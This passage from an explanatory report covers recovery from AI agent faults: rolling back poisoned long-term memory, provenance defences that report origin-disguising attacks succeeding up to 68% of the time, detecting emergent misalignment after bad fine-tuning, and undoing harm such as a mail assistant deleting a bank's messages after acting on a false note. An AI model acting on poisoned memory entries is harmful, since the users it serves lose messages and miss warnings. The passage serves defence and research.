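Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back the memory when about a quarter of it is poisoned, though they did not test this. Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool from the security organisation OWASP, offers snapshots for this purpose, according to *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense* by Vectorize, which makes a competing product. The tool also stores hashes of values that should never change. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the tool's developers still plan to test it against attackers who know its rules.

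Like a checkpoint rollback, a memory rollback removes good changes along with bad ones. If the false note entered three weeks ago, the agent loses three weeks of genuine notes unless someone reviews them and adds them back. Rollback is harder when several agents share a memory, as Jing and colleagues point out, because other agents may already have acted on the false entry or passed it on.

There is little evidence from deployed products. Chu lists three "production incidents", including one in which a web document silently corrupted an agent's long-term memory, but cites no source for it and names no product. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which people manipulated Meta's customer support agents with false information, but does not say that this poisoned the agents' memory.

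### The steps of a full recovery

To recover, the developer has to detect the fault, find how far it has spread, delete the bad memory entry or retrain the model, check the repair and reverse what the agent did while the fault was present.

| Step | After bad fine-tuning | After memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Measured, with known faults | Measured, mostly with known attacks |
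| Find the extent | Partly, with prompts that resemble the bad data | Partly, by replaying known failures |
| Remove the fault | Measured | Measured |
| Check the repair | Measured for emergent misalignment | Measured on the tasks used for the clean-up |
| Reverse side effects | No measurements | No measurements |

Developers may be able to detect bad fine-tuning before a model visibly misbehaves. In the OpenAI experiments, the feature linked to questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test still measured 0% misalignment. But the researchers already knew what kind of fault to look for.

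Finding the extent of the damage is harder in memory because agents base new entries on old ones. An agent that acts on a false note may store the result as a successful example, so deleting the original note doesn't remove the error. An agent's own summary can also hide that a claim came from an untrusted source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks that disguise an entry's origin in these ways succeed up to 68% of the time against existing defences. Its proposed defence attaches the origin to each entry when the agent writes it, much as signed prompts do, and stopped all the attacks in its tests. It can't reconstruct the origin of entries stored before it was installed.

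The last step takes place mostly outside the model and its memory. After the company removes the false note from the mail assistant, someone still has to restore the bank's messages from a backup and find out whether staff missed a payment or a fraud warning. This is much easier if the assistant's log records which notes it retrieved before each action, because the company can then list every deletion that followed retrieval of the false note. Without such records, the company would have to check every message the assistant deleted since the note could first have entered its memory. MemAudit depends on similar records to replay a failure.
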